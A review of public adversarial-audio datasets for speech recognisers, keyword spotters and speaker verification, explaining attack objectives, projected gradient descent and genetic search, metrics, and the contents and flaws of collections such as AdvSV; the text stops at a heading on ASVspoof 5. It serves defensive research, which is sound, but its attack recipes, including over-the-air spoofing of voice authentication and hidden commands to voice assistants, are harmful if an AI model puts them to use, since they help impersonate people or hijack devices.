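# Public datasets of adversarial audio for testing attacks and defences

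## What an adversarial audio example is

An adversarial audio example is a recording deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The alteration is usually faint. A listener hears the original words, perhaps with a little hiss, while a speech-to-text model may produce an entirely different sentence. Researchers have created such recordings to attack several kinds of models that take sound as input, and some have published the files so that others can test attacks and defences on the same material.

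An adversarial example is x′ = x + δ, where x is the original recording and δ is the perturbation, the signal that an attacker adds. The recording is a list of numbers called samples, often 16,000 for each second of sound. In their survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) require that the model's output for x′ differ from its output for x, and that the size of δ stay within some bound ε. The bound is not a very good proxy for what a human listener would notice, because two perturbations of equal size can differ a good deal in how audible they are.

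An adversarial audio example misleads a model but should still sound like something harmless to people. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) illustrates this with a recording of "yes" that people still hear as "yes" but the model labels "no". The paper distinguishes such examples from ultrasonic commands, which people cannot hear, and garbled commands, which people hear as noise. Both kinds of command had worked against voice assistants before 2018.

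### The systems and the attacks

A speech recogniser turns speech into text. A keyword spotter chooses one label from a short list of commands, such as "stop" or "left". A speaker verification system checks whether speakers are who they claim to be. It computes a similarity score between a new recording and one that the claimed person enrolled earlier, and accepts the speaker if the score reaches a fixed threshold. A sound classifier identifies the source of a sound, such as a siren or a barking dog. An attacker may target any of these models, and the one attacked is called the victim model.

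A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong output. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, altered audiobook sentences so that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, transcribed them as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output. *TransferBreaker* (2026) lists people who would want to make a transcript unusable, since that is enough to get speech past moderation, keyword search or compliance monitoring. Untargeted attacks seemed hardly worth doing in the early work on speech. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, remarked that making a recogniser misspell one word of "test sentence" does little for an attacker, which is true of one misspelling but not of a transcript with half its words wrong.

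Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's parameters, as Carlini and Wagner had those of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser with an open-source implementation by Mozilla. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit audio and observe the output, as Alzantot and colleagues did. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the example on a surrogate model and then uses it against a different victim, without needing to query the victim first. The success rate depends heavily on the pair of models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *AdvSV* that examples computed on one speaker-verification model, ECAPA, succeeded against another, RawNet, in 54.9% of attempts, while examples computed on RawNet succeeded against ECAPA in only 10.6%.

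Attacks also differ in how the sound reaches the model. Most attacks feed the model a file directly. An over-the-air attack plays the file through a loudspeaker and a microphone records it again, so the perturbation must still work after the room and both devices have altered it. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) played attack files on a small portable loudspeaker to a laptop's built-in microphone. He had prepared the perturbation by simulating more than 700 rooms. His best file produced the exact target sentence in four of ten playbacks, and the perturbation was still audible as noise.

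Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each recording, but a universal attack uses the same one on many recordings. Olivier and Raj trained a universal perturbation that made Whisper detect the wrong language and increased its transcription errors in every language they tried.

### Three ways to compute a perturbation

Carlini and Wagner's problem is easy to state: find the quietest δ for which the model transcribes x + δ as the target phrase t. Solving it in that form is hard, because the transcript either matches or does not, and gradient descent needs a quantity that improves by degrees. They therefore replaced the condition with a loss ℓ, a number that falls as the model gives the target phrase more probability, and solved

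minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

The first term is the energy of the perturbation. The constant c sets how much producing the target phrase counts relative to keeping the perturbation quiet. In the constraint, dB(·) is the level of the loudest sample in decibels, so τ limits how close the perturbation's peak may come to the recording's peak. The attacker starts with a large τ, lowers it each time the search finds a δ that works, and continues until the search finds no further solution.

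The same objective is still in use. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), a defence study, gives it with the loudness limit written as a cap on the largest value in δ. (Papers do not agree on which term c multiplies. In Olivier and Raj's version it multiplies the energy, so a large c there favours a quiet perturbation, where in the original it favours reaching the phrase.)

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of volunteers' speech, and chose ten wrong phrases as targets for each. Every attack produced the exact target phrase, with a perturbation that peaked on average 31 dB below the speech, roughly the gap between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. They could also make classical music transcribe as speech, and speech transcribe as nothing. Each example took about an hour to make on one graphics card.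 Slight random noise was enough to undo an ordinary example, and none survived being played over the air.

Projected gradient descent turns the problem round. Carlini and Wagner fix the outcome and shrink the perturbation; here the attacker fixes the largest permitted perturbation and looks for the most damaging one inside that limit. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, set it out for speaker verification, where the attacker wants an impostor's recording to pass as the enrolled person:

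x(next) = clip( x(now) + α · sign(g) )

The attacker starts from the impostor's recording and computes g, the gradient of the attack's objective, here the similarity score. For each sample, the sign of g shows whether raising or lowering it would increase the score. The attacker moves every sample by the same small step α in the direction that increases the score, then clips any change larger than ε back to that limit. This repeats until the score reaches the threshold or the attacker has taken a set number of steps. The 2023 *AdvSV* study used 20 steps of size 0.004 and achieved success rates of 98.9% to 100% when the surrogate and victim were the same model. The procedure is the same against a speech recogniser, except that an untargeted attacker increases the loss on the correct transcript.

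Both of these methods need gradients. Alzantot and colleagues did without, partly because they took the first stage of a speech model, which converts the waveform into frequency features, to be something one could not efficiently differentiate through. (Carlini and Wagner did differentiate through it, the same year.) Their genetic search keeps a population of candidate recordings:

1. Make the first candidates by adding random noise to the least significant bits of randomly chosen samples.
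2. Submit each candidate to the model and read off the score for the target label.
3. Stop if the best candidate already gets the target label.
4. Otherwise pick pairs of parents, favouring high scores, and mix each pair into a child.
5. Add a little random noise to the children, with small probability, and go back to step 2 with the children as the new population.

With a limit of 500 rounds, this method reached the target in 87% of attempts against a keyword spotter, taking a median of 37 seconds per file. The study also tested the results on people, which many later studies do not do. Twenty-three listeners labelled 1,500 of the successful clips; 89% of the labels were the original word and 0.6% were the attacker's. The method needs the model's score for every label, which a deployed service may not return.

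### Measuring an attack

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the original recording with the power of the perturbation, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(power of x / power of δ) = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

A higher figure means a fainter perturbation. At 40 dB, the perturbation has one ten-thousandth of the signal's power and, because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, one hundredth of its amplitude. Samples in a 16-bit recording can range from about -32,768 to 32,768. If their typical (root-mean-square) value is 3,000, the perturbation's typical value is 30 at 40 dB and 300 at 20 dB.

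As an approximate rule, Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, say that noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB does not disturb comprehension and that noise becomes imperceptible somewhere between 30 and 40 dB. Their printed formula for the ratio wrongly puts the factor 20 inside the logarithm, which would turn 40 dB into 3.3, but the bound they derive from it, ε = ‖x‖ / 10^(SNR/20), is correct. Carlini and Wagner's −31 dB compares the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the original audio, not their average power, so a table of signal-to-noise ratios should not list it as 31 dB. *Dompteur* (2021) uses the segmental signal-to-noise ratio as a more accurate measure of distortion, but still treats it as only an approximation of the noise people perceive.

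Word error rate is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate a transcript from a reference text, divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "close the front door" and the transcript is "close front doors", there is one deletion and one substitution in four words, so the rate is 50%. The rate can pass 100% because a transcript can contain any number of extra words. Whisper's smallest multilingual model reached 103% under projected gradient descent at 35 dB. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) caps the rate at 100%, so its figures can differ from uncapped ones for the same transcripts.

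The reference transcript also matters: an untargeted attack is strong if the word error rate is high against what the person said, while a targeted attack is strong if the rate is low against the attacker's phrase. Measured against what the person said, the genetic search did not carry over well to full speech recognisers. When Olivier and Raj ran it on seven of them, with the easier, untargeted goal and a rather loud 20 dB perturbation, word error rates rose by only about 7 to 20 percentage points. Gradient-based attacks were more effective. At 40 dB, projected gradient descent raised the largest Whisper model's word error rate from 1.6% to 34.1%. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a word error rate of 78.23% for attack audio played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded by smartphones.

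Success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the intended wrong output, so it depends on how "intended" is defined. For a recogniser, it often means an exact match with the target sentence, which is strict. In Protopopov's best experiment, the success rate was 40% while the word error rate against the target was 9%, so many of the failures were near misses. For speaker verification, it means a score at or above the threshold. Wang, Lei and colleagues also require the original recording to have scored below the threshold, because otherwise an impostor whom the system would have accepted anyway counts as a successful attack.

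Equal error rate measures how often a system makes mistakes when it answers yes or no by comparing a score with a threshold. Raising the threshold of a speaker-verification system makes it reject more impostors but also more genuine speakers. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the proportion of impostors accepted equals the proportion of genuine speakers rejected. Lower is better, and guessing would give 50%. The four victim models in *AdvSV* had rates between 1.03% and 2.08% on unaltered speech. Researchers calculate a separate equal error rate for detectors of adversarial audio, where the two mistakes are flagging a bona fide recording (a genuine one with no perturbation) and missing an adversarial one.

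### Why researchers wanted shared files

A dataset of adversarial examples is a set of stored audio files that have already been perturbed, usually to attack a particular model. It is easily confused with the clean corpus from which the files were made. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) lists the usual corpora, including LibriSpeech (about 1,000 hours of audiobooks) and VoxCeleb (celebrity interviews from YouTube), neither of which contains any attacks. When a paper reports an attack "on LibriSpeech", it normally means that the researchers perturbed clean recordings from that corpus themselves, and they may never have released the perturbed files.

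Attack code is a program that makes new adversarial examples, and its output depends on the settings and the victim model. A benchmark that runs attacks afresh packages this code with models and metrics, so that it can test each new model on perturbations computed against that model. Olivier and Raj released a toolkit for this with their comparison. Stored files don't change, so they are a weaker test of new defences, but they are worth having because two detectors can be tested on exactly the same audio.

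For years, researchers mostly tested their detectors on adversarial examples they had generated themselves. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) used the genetic attack on a keyword spotter, with ten words and 20 examples for each pair of source and target, 1,800 in all. In *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition* (2019), Samizade, Tan and colleagues generated another 1,800, apparently by the same method and also with 20 per pair, though they did publish theirs. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) made its own set from LibriSpeech and Common Voice. If one of these detectors scores higher than another, we can't tell from the published percentages whether it is better or its examples were easier to detect.

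Research on speaker verification had the same problem. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "each individual study constructs its dataset for countermeasure research." Over-the-air experiments are even harder to repeat, because they require the same loudspeaker, microphone and room as well as the same code. Sharing examples also saves computing time. Protopopov's one file with a 40% success rate took 11.5 hours to compute. Some researchers still build their own test sets even though public collections now exist. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) tests its defence on 4,000 trials drawn from VoxCeleb1 for that study.

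## What the speech recognition collections contain

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner made a thousand adversarial recordings by pairing each of 100 clips with ten wrong phrases, and they announced in their paper that their code and dataset were available. The dataset on the release page contains the clean source audio, which is the first 100 clips in the test portion of Common Voice, but not the thousand recordings. The only attack audio there is a handful of demonstrations. In one, "without the dataset the article is useless" is transcribed as "okay google browse to evil dot com". In another, four seconds of a Bach cello suite are transcribed as "speech can be embedded in music". The rest show the attack at three levels of distortion, so visitors can hear the perturbation get louder.

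The page is still useful. Carlini and Wagner published their attack code there under the BSD licence, which allows almost any reuse, and gave a checksum for the DeepSpeech model they attacked. A checksum is a short string computed from the contents of a file, so a researcher whose copy of the model gives the same string can be confident of having the same model. With the code and the model, anyone can make a similar set of attacks. It won't be the same set, because Carlini and Wagner drew the ten phrases for each clip at random from those that were wrong and that the model could in theory output. (DeepSpeech divides audio into 50 frames a second and outputs at most one character per frame, so a two-second clip can never transcribe as more than 100 characters.)

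Carlini and Wagner's second loss function lowered the average perturbation from 31 dB to 38 dB below the speech, but the quieter examples were only sure to work with greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest character in every frame. With beam search, which compares several candidate sentences, the transcript often moved towards the target phrase without matching it. A dataset entry for such an example therefore needs to record the decoder as well as the model. Carlini and Wagner also had to make perturbations about 15 dB louder for examples to survive MP3 compression, so an ordinary example may stop working when saved as an MP3.

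### The thousand files, and what Zeng and colleagues added

Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018) obtained most of the missing recordings, 990 adversarial examples, from Carlini and Wagner. They included them in the collection they assembled in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, which has 2,400 adversarial examples and 2,400 bona fide recordings. They made the collection public in May 2019 and described it as the largest audio set they knew of.

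Zeng and colleagues made the other 1,410 attacks themselves. They made 810 with Carlini and Wagner's white-box method, using random LibriSpeech clips as the source audio and Carlini and Wagner's English sentences as targets. They made the remaining 600 with a black-box method that combines a genetic search with an estimate of the gradient. The black-box method could embed only two words in a file, and its perturbations were larger. It was also slower, taking 90 minutes per example on average, compared with 18 for the white-box method. Making all 1,410 files one after another would take about 48 days.

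All 2,400 bona fide recordings come from LibriSpeech, but the 990 inherited attacks, 41% of the adversarial half, were made from Common Voice clips. A detector that analyses the sound could therefore learn to tell audiobook narration from volunteers' recordings and appear to be detecting perturbations. Zeng and colleagues' detector is less exposed to this problem because it compares transcripts from several recognisers instead of analysing the waveform directly. Adding bona fide recordings from Common Voice would reduce the problem for researchers using the files with an acoustic detector.

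The collection also shows that a stored attack can work on one version of a recogniser and fail on another. Zeng and colleagues checked every adversarial file against DeepSpeech version 0.1.0, and they report results for one file on four recognisers. The speaker says "I wish you wouldn't". Version 0.1.0 transcribes this as "A sight for sore eyes", as the attacker intended. Version 0.1.1, which has the same architecture but some implementation changes, transcribes it as "I wish you live". Google's and Amazon's commercial recognisers both transcribe it correctly.

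They had a similar experience with CommanderSong, an attack on the open-source recogniser Kaldi. Changing one Kaldi setting from 1 to 3 stopped the attack files from working. They also tried a published method for making files that fool two recognisers, which first attacks Kaldi and then uses the result as the starting audio for an attack on DeepSpeech. The resulting files fooled only DeepSpeech. Users of a collection need to know the version and settings of the recogniser it targets, as well as a name such as "DeepSpeech" or "Kaldi".

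### A grid of clip lengths and phrase lengths

Zeng and colleagues gathered much of their material from what already existed. Samizade and colleagues planned theirs from the start, in two parts. Dataset A contains white-box attacks on DeepSpeech (the paper gives no version number) made with Carlini and Wagner's method at its default settings. The source clips come from Common Voice and fall into three classes: short clips of 1–2 seconds, medium clips of 3–4 seconds and long clips of 6–7 seconds. There are 100 clips in each class. The target phrases also have three lengths:

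- "Open all doors"
- "Switch off wifi connection"
- "I need a reservation for sixteen people at the seafood restaurant down the street"

Samizade and colleagues attacked every clip with every phrase, making 3 × 3 × 100 = 900 adversarial examples. Some Common Voice recordings run for minutes with no speech, so the researchers used only clips in which a voice activity detector, a program that detects when someone is talking, marked more than 68% of the audio as speech.

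The bona fide half of dataset A is 900 other Common Voice clips, 300 from each length class. The lengths match those of the attacked clips, so a detector can't use duration to tell the two halves apart. None of the 900 is the original of an attacked clip, so a user who wants to isolate a perturbation by subtraction also needs the 300 source clips.

Petersen, Lassen and Schiøler (2019), in *Deep Learning Based Adversarial Examples Detection for Speech Recognition*, did have the source clips. Their master's thesis at Aalborg University had one of the collection's creators as supervisor. They subtracted each original from its adversarial version and measured the signal-to-noise ratio in every cell of the grid:

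| Source clip | 14-character phrase | 26-character phrase | 81-character phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 seconds | 30.26 dB | 25.07 dB | 3.40 dB |
| 3–4 seconds | 31.17 dB | 27.76 dB | 19.66 dB |
| 6–7 seconds | 33.02 dB | 30.20 dB | 25.25 dB |

Eight of the nine cells lie between roughly 20 and 33 dB, where a listener might hear some noise but could easily follow the speech. In the ninth, the perturbation has nearly half the power of the speech. The long phrase has 81 characters, and at one character per frame DeepSpeech needs at least 1.6 seconds of audio to output it. The attack therefore had to control almost every frame of a short clip.

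Carlini and Wagner had estimated that each extra character in the target adds about 0.1 dB of distortion. By that rule, going from the shortest phrase to the longest should add about 7 dB. It added just under 8 dB in the long clips, which is close, considering that Carlini and Wagner compared peaks and the thesis compared average levels, but it added 27 dB in the short clips. The rule seems to hold only when the clip has room for the phrase. One in nine adversarial clips in dataset A is therefore much noisier than the rest, and an average over the whole set hides this.

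Dataset B contains attacks on a keyword spotter, made with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search. Its recordings come from Speech Commands, Google's public set of single spoken words. Samizade and colleagues chose ten words (down, go, left, no, off, on, right, stop, up and yes), took 20 recordings of each and altered every recording nine times, once towards each of the other words, to make 1,800 adversarial examples. The dataset also has 1,800 bona fide recordings, 180 of each word. Every file lasts about a second, and the folders group the attacks first by target word and then by the word the speaker said.

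The perturbations in dataset B are loud. Petersen and colleagues measured an average signal-to-noise ratio of 10.35 dB, which means the perturbation has about 9% of the power of the speech. Only the worst cell of dataset A is noisier. They caution against comparing the two datasets directly, because dataset B contains single words and dataset A contains sentences. Samizade and colleagues noticed that the white-box perturbations are small but have distinctive patterns, while the black-box ones are larger and look more like ordinary background noise. According to the thesis, both kinds spread across all frequencies and alter the high ones proportionally more, because speech has less energy there.

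Petersen and colleagues point out a problem with the grid design but do not resolve it. Each attacked recording appears three times in dataset A and nine times in dataset B, with the same voice and room each time. If some versions end up in a detector's training data and others in its test data, the detector may simply recognise the recording. Samizade and colleagues avoided this in their own experiments by keeping the source recordings for training and testing separate, but a random split of the downloaded files does not preserve that separation.

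Samizade and colleagues offer the two datasets as archives of 198 MB and 88 MB, and the download page was still online in February 2026. The page lists bona fide and adversarial files, but not the source clips that the thesis used. It places the archives under "the Creative Commons license", like the corpora they come from, but does not specify which one. This omission matters because Creative Commons has several licences, and some forbid commercial use or altered copies.

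### The Whisper collection

Every attack in the Zeng and Samizade collections is targeted. Zeng and colleagues gave the usual reason, that an untargeted attack can't make a voice assistant carry out the attacker's command. Olivier and Raj's study of Whisper took untargeted attacks seriously. Olivier (2022) released the study's audio as *whisper_adversarial_examples* in October of that year on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

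The collection has three kinds of attack. The targeted recordings are meant to make Whisper output "OK Google, browse to evil.com", the phrase from Carlini and Wagner's demonstration. The untargeted recordings come in two strengths, with average signal-to-noise ratios of 35 and 40 dB. The language recordings are meant to make Whisper misidentify the spoken language. The original speech is in English, Italian, Indonesian, Danish, Czech, Lithuanian or Armenian, and the target language is English, Tagalog or Serbian. The source recordings come from LibriSpeech and the multilingual edition of Common Voice.

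In the targeted and untargeted parts, each Whisper model has its own split, a named portion of the data containing the attacks computed against that model. Another split contains the unmodified originals. Users can therefore subtract the original from the attack to obtain the perturbation, and can measure how many mistakes Whisper makes on the same sentences without an attack. Neither is possible with the bona fide files in the Samizade archives. Olivier and Raj's word error rates of 34.1% and 103% came from different models and different attack strengths, so an error rate for "the Whisper collection" means little unless the model and attack strength are also given.

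The sample code on the card for Olivier's dataset (the page that describes it) has a mistake that should be corrected before it is used to score the files. It passes the two transcripts to the scoring function in the wrong order, so the function treats Whisper's output as the reference and divides by the number of words in that output. If the speaker says ten words and Whisper transcribes twenty unrelated ones, the word error rate is 200%, but the sample code gives 100%. The code understates the rate most for the most damaging untargeted attacks, which make Whisper produce a lot of extra text.

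The Hugging Face repository, as Olivier set it up, contains the card and a short loading script, while the audio is stored in archives elsewhere. Olivier changed the script in November 2022 to point to what he called permanent paths. Hugging Face does not show a preview because it would have to run the script, and a script can do anything on the machine that runs it. Users can read the script before running it, or follow the card's link to the raw archives. The card describes the splits but does not list the number of clips.

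Olivier released the whole collection under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse and alteration with credit. Olivier's full card lists the source licences as CC BY 4.0 for LibriSpeech and MPL 2.0, a software licence, for Common Voice. Samizade and colleagues, however, describe Common Voice as a Creative Commons corpus. The terms may have differed between releases, but a company that wants to reuse either collection would be wise to check them with Mozilla.

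Olivier also published *librispeech_asr_adversarial*, a smaller set of 85 LibriSpeech clips in four versions (natural, adv_0.04, adv_0.015 and adv_0.015_RIR), 340 files in all. The numbers are probably limits on how far the attack may move any sample, as a fraction of the largest possible value. If so, the 0.04 limit allows a perturbation 8.5 dB louder than the 0.015 limit. RIR stands for room impulse response, a measurement of how a room reflects a single sharp sound, which researchers use to simulate playback in that room. The RIR version is useful because the larger collections contain only attacks meant for direct input as files, but a simulation still leaves out much of what a real loudspeaker and microphone do to a signal.

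### What the older files are still good for

DeepSpeech 0.1.0 is obsolete, and running it takes some work. Mozilla versions each DeepSpeech model so that users don't load it into an incompatible program. By release 0.5.1, it advised anyone whose model was too old to get a newer model, re-export the old one or use an older program. A newer model won't work for checking the attacks in the Zeng collection, because the file that fooled version 0.1.0 already failed on version 0.1.1. The user needs the old model, and probably the old program too. The keyword spotter behind dataset B is a small classifier from the same era, so fooling it reveals very little about current recognisers.

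Without the victim, a detector that takes only the audio as input, like the neural network that Samizade and colleagues trained on their own files, can still run on every recording in these collections. Researchers can also study the perturbations wherever they have the original recordings. The kind of detector that Zeng and colleagues proposed needs a working copy of DeepSpeech 0.1.0, because it compares the victim's transcript with those of other recognisers.

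A new recogniser's failure to output the attacker's phrase for an old file is only weak evidence that it is secure. DeepSpeech 0.1.1 did not output the attacker's phrase for the "sore eyes" file, but it still misheard the speaker, and it has the same architecture as the version that the attack fooled. According to *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, current attacks often transfer poorly to recognisers other than the one they were computed on. The Whisper files are easier to test on the model they were computed against, because the sample code downloads it from the same site as the dataset. But they date from 2022 and contain no attacks computed against later models.

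New attack papers don't always come with new collections of adversarial audio. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), for example, describes an attack tested on the clean LibriSpeech and Common Voice corpora with publicly available models. According to its reproducibility statement, the researchers will release the code once they have approval.

The table compares the public releases. "Bona fide" counts only recordings that come with the release.

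| Collection | Source audio | Victim and attack | Targets | Adversarial files | Bona fide files | Access and licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, release page | Common Voice; one music clip | DeepSpeech, with model checksum; white-box | Mostly other Common Voice sentences | A handful of demonstrations | 100 source clips | Direct download; BSD licence for the code |
| Zeng and colleagues | LibriSpeech and Common Voice | DeepSpeech 0.1.0; 1,800 white-box, 600 black-box | Carlini and Wagner's sentences; two-word phrases for black-box | 2,400 | 2,400, all LibriSpeech | Public since May 2019 |
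| Samizade and colleagues, dataset A | Common Voice | DeepSpeech, version not given; white-box | Three phrases of different lengths | 900 | 900, not the attacked clips | 198 MB archive; "Creative Commons" |
| Samizade and colleagues, dataset B | Speech Commands | Keyword spotter; black-box | Nine other words for each spoken word | 1,800 | 1,800, equal numbers of each word | 88 MB archive; "Creative Commons" |
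| Olivier, Whisper collection | LibriSpeech and multilingual Common Voice | Whisper, separate attacks for each model | One phrase; any error; wrong language | Not given on the card | Unmodified originals | Loading script or raw archives; CC BY 4.0 |
| Olivier, LibriSpeech set | LibriSpeech | Two perturbation sizes, one also with a room impulse response | Not given in the listing | 255 | 85 originals | Loading script |

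## Collections for speaker verification and fake-voice detection

An attack on a speech recogniser has to produce a sentence, while an attack on speaker verification only has to raise the similarity score. To compute that score, a verification model converts each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to describe the voice and ignore the words. It then compares two embeddings, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Wang, Lei and colleagues write the condition for a successful attack as

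f(xₑ, xᵥ + δ) ≥ τ

where f is the similarity score, xₑ is the enrolled recording, xᵥ is the impostor's original recording and τ is the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.4 and the impostor scores 0.1, the perturbation has to raise the score by 0.3. The resulting file may fail against a higher threshold or a different recording of the enrolled person. To check a stored attack, a user therefore needs the model, the enrolment recording and the threshold.

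When the attack is played over the air, the condition becomes f(xₑ, o(xᵥ + δ)) ≥ τ, where o is the combined effect of the loudspeaker, room and microphone on the sound. The impostor's unaltered recording should still score below τ after the same playback. Otherwise, the playback rather than the perturbation might have caused the acceptance.

### Why over-the-air studies need shared recordings

Because o is different in every laboratory, two groups could play the same file to the same model and correctly measure different success rates. For AdvSV, the 2023 collection, Wang, Li and colleagues played one set of attack files through three loudspeakers and recorded them on three phones. In the same room, the success rate against XVec, one of their models, was 71.9% with a $90 loudspeaker and an iOS phone, and 55.5% with a $50 loudspeaker and the cheaper of two Android phones.

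The paper identifies the equipment only by price and type of phone, so nobody could rebuild the set-up from the description. Researchers who use the recordings don't need to rebuild it, because the playback has already been done and they all start from the same audio.

### How the two AdvSV collections were made

AdvSV uses speech from VoxCeleb1, a corpus of celebrity interviews. Wang, Li and colleagues attacked four verification models (ECAPA, RawNet, ResNet and XVec) in two ways. First, they ran projected gradient descent against a single model. Then, in an ensemble attack, they ran it against three models in turn until one file fooled all three, and kept the fourth to test transfer. They played every file in a soundproof studio, with the phone 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker at 90 degrees.

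The paper gives the size of the collection as a product:

4,368 clips × 4 models × 2 attacks × 3 loudspeakers × 3 phones = 314,496

The arithmetic is right, but its first number does not quite match the text. The researchers say they kept 25% of 18,860 test items, which would be 4,715. The figure used, 4,368, is about 23%, and the paper does not account for the other 347. The total also leaves out the 34,944 perturbed files played through the loudspeakers, although the paper reports success rates for them. Since the product counts every combination, it appears to include failed attacks as well as successful ones.

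AdvSV 2.0, from 2025, is twice as large, with 629,735 clips and about 800 hours of audio. Its speech comes from Libri-Light, a corpus of audiobook readings. Wang, Lei and colleagues took two clips of about four seconds from each of 5,669 speakers. The studio, distance and equipment price tiers are the same as before.

The counts in the paper imply that each speaker contributes one impostor clip, which is used for eight attacks, one on each of the four models and one on each group of three. (The paper's "8 targeted ASV models" are these four models and four groups.) Each attack exists as a file and as nine re-recordings, which gives 5,669 × 8 × 10 = 453,520 clips. The remaining 176,215 come from another method that prepares the attack for playback.

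The later attacks are also more tightly limited. Wang, Lei and colleagues changed each sample by at most 0.01, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, and used steps of 0.0005. The 2023 paper gives a step eight times as large and no value for the limit. A difference in success rate between the two collections could come from these settings as easily as from the change of corpus.

The 2023 paper gives equal error rates on VoxCeleb1 of 1.03% for ResNet and 2.08% for XVec, but the 2025 paper swaps the two figures. This small error could confuse users who want to check that they have the right models.

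Wang, Li and colleagues announced a release under a CC BY licence, and the 2025 paper describes AdvSV 2.0 as open-source. Anyone planning to use either in a study should first check that the full audio can be downloaded, not only the demonstration clips.

### How well the attacks transfer

The attacks in AdvSV 2.0 always succeed when the attacker has the victim model and submits the audio as a file. The table gives their success rates against models that the attacker did not use to create them. These transfer results are more informative because a real attacker rarely has the victim model.

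| Victim model | Best single surrogate, as a file | Other three models together, as a file | Other three together, after playback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet | 72.0% (ECAPA) | 88.9% | 79.5% |
| ECAPA | 56.7% (XVec) | 70.3% | 57.8% |
| ResNet | 49.1% (ECAPA) | 66.7% | 60.3% |
| XVec | 78.2% (ECAPA) | 88.2% | 75.8% |

Attacks computed on three models at once succeeded 14.5 percentage points more often, on average, than attacks computed on the best single surrogate. The best surrogate is a strong baseline, since an attacker who didn't know which one was best would often do much worse. Files computed on RawNet alone fooled the other three models in only 11% to 23% of attempts.

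Playback usually weakened transfer attacks. In the table, it lowered the ensemble attacks' success rates by 6 to 13 percentage points. It had a larger effect on one attack made with full knowledge of the victim model. The success rate of files computed on RawNet and used against RawNet fell from 100% to 33.5%, while the same kind of attack on ECAPA, ResNet and XVec was unaffected.

The two papers explain RawNet's behaviour differently. The 2023 paper, which found a similar fall, attributes it to RawNet needing more than the fixed 20 steps of gradient descent. The 2025 paper attributes it to the features the models use. RawNet learns its own features from the waveform, whereas the other three models start from a standard summary of the spectrum based on human hearing, which is less sensitive to playback distortion.

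The later explanation is plausible, but only one of the four models works on raw waveforms, so the experiment can't separate the effect of raw-waveform input from RawNet's other peculiarities. The number of steps could also matter. In AdvSV 2.0 the search stops as soon as the score reaches the threshold, which may leave an attack with very little margin to lose in playback. The attacks on ECAPA stopped by the same rule and survived, so a thin margin can't be the full explanation unless the last step overshoots further on some models than on others.

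The price of the loudspeaker also doesn't reliably predict the result. The 2023 paper concludes that better equipment helps the attacker, but in AdvSV 2.0 the RawNet attack succeeded in about 39% of attempts through the $90 loudspeaker and 31% through the $300 one, averaged over the three phones.

### The replay simulator

Wang, Lei and colleagues tried to recover the effectiveness that attacks lost when played aloud. They trained a neural network on pairs of clean and re-recorded speech to predict how a clip would sound after being played through a given loudspeaker and recorded on a given phone. An attacker can use this simulator to prepare a perturbation for playback and test it on the predicted recording before playing anything aloud.

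They tested it on four attacks. The RawNet attack's success rate after playback doubled, from 33.5% to 66.9%. The ensemble attack on ECAPA rose from 57.8% to 75.8%. The ensemble attack on RawNet barely changed overall, from 79.5% to 80.8%, and its success rate fell in three of the nine combinations of loudspeaker and phone. The direct attack on ECAPA was already at 100% and could not improve. The paper gives the average gain as 17.8 percentage points, but the figures in its table average 13.2, or 17.6 without the direct attack on ECAPA.

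The collection has only 31,465 of the 51,021 clips (5,669 × 9) that would make up a complete set of re-recordings for the ensemble attack on ECAPA. The table of counts does not show why the other 38% are missing. If the researchers dropped clips for a reason related to how well they worked, the 75.8% success rate would be affected.

### One studio and four related models

Wang, Li and colleagues chose a soundproof studio with the phone 30 centimetres away to isolate the effects of the equipment. The setup serves that purpose well, but it also makes attacks easy, because there is no background noise and hardly any echo, and the sound arrives loud. We therefore can't tell from either collection whether the attacks would work from across a living room, in a moving car or beside a television.

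The four victim models were all trained on VoxCeleb2, a larger collection of the same kind as VoxCeleb1, and three take the same spectral features as input. A perturbation that fools three of the models has therefore already fooled models trained on the same data as the fourth. Transfer to a commercial system with a different design and private training data might be much lower. The attack methods are also all versions of projected gradient descent.

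Wang, Lei and colleagues also make a generous assumption about what the attacker knows. Their algorithm uses the enrolment recording to compute the gradient, although they say attackers typically cannot obtain that recording. A real attacker would more likely have some other recording of the same person, perhaps from a video. The published figures do not show how much the success rate would fall in that case, which is important for anyone running such a system to know.

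Both collections also cover only impostors who want to be accepted as someone else. A person who wants to avoid being recognised, for example by a system that looks for known fraudsters, would need an untargeted attack. Neither collection includes audio passed through a telephone codec, which would compress the speech in a call to a bank.

### The adversarial part of ASVspoof 5

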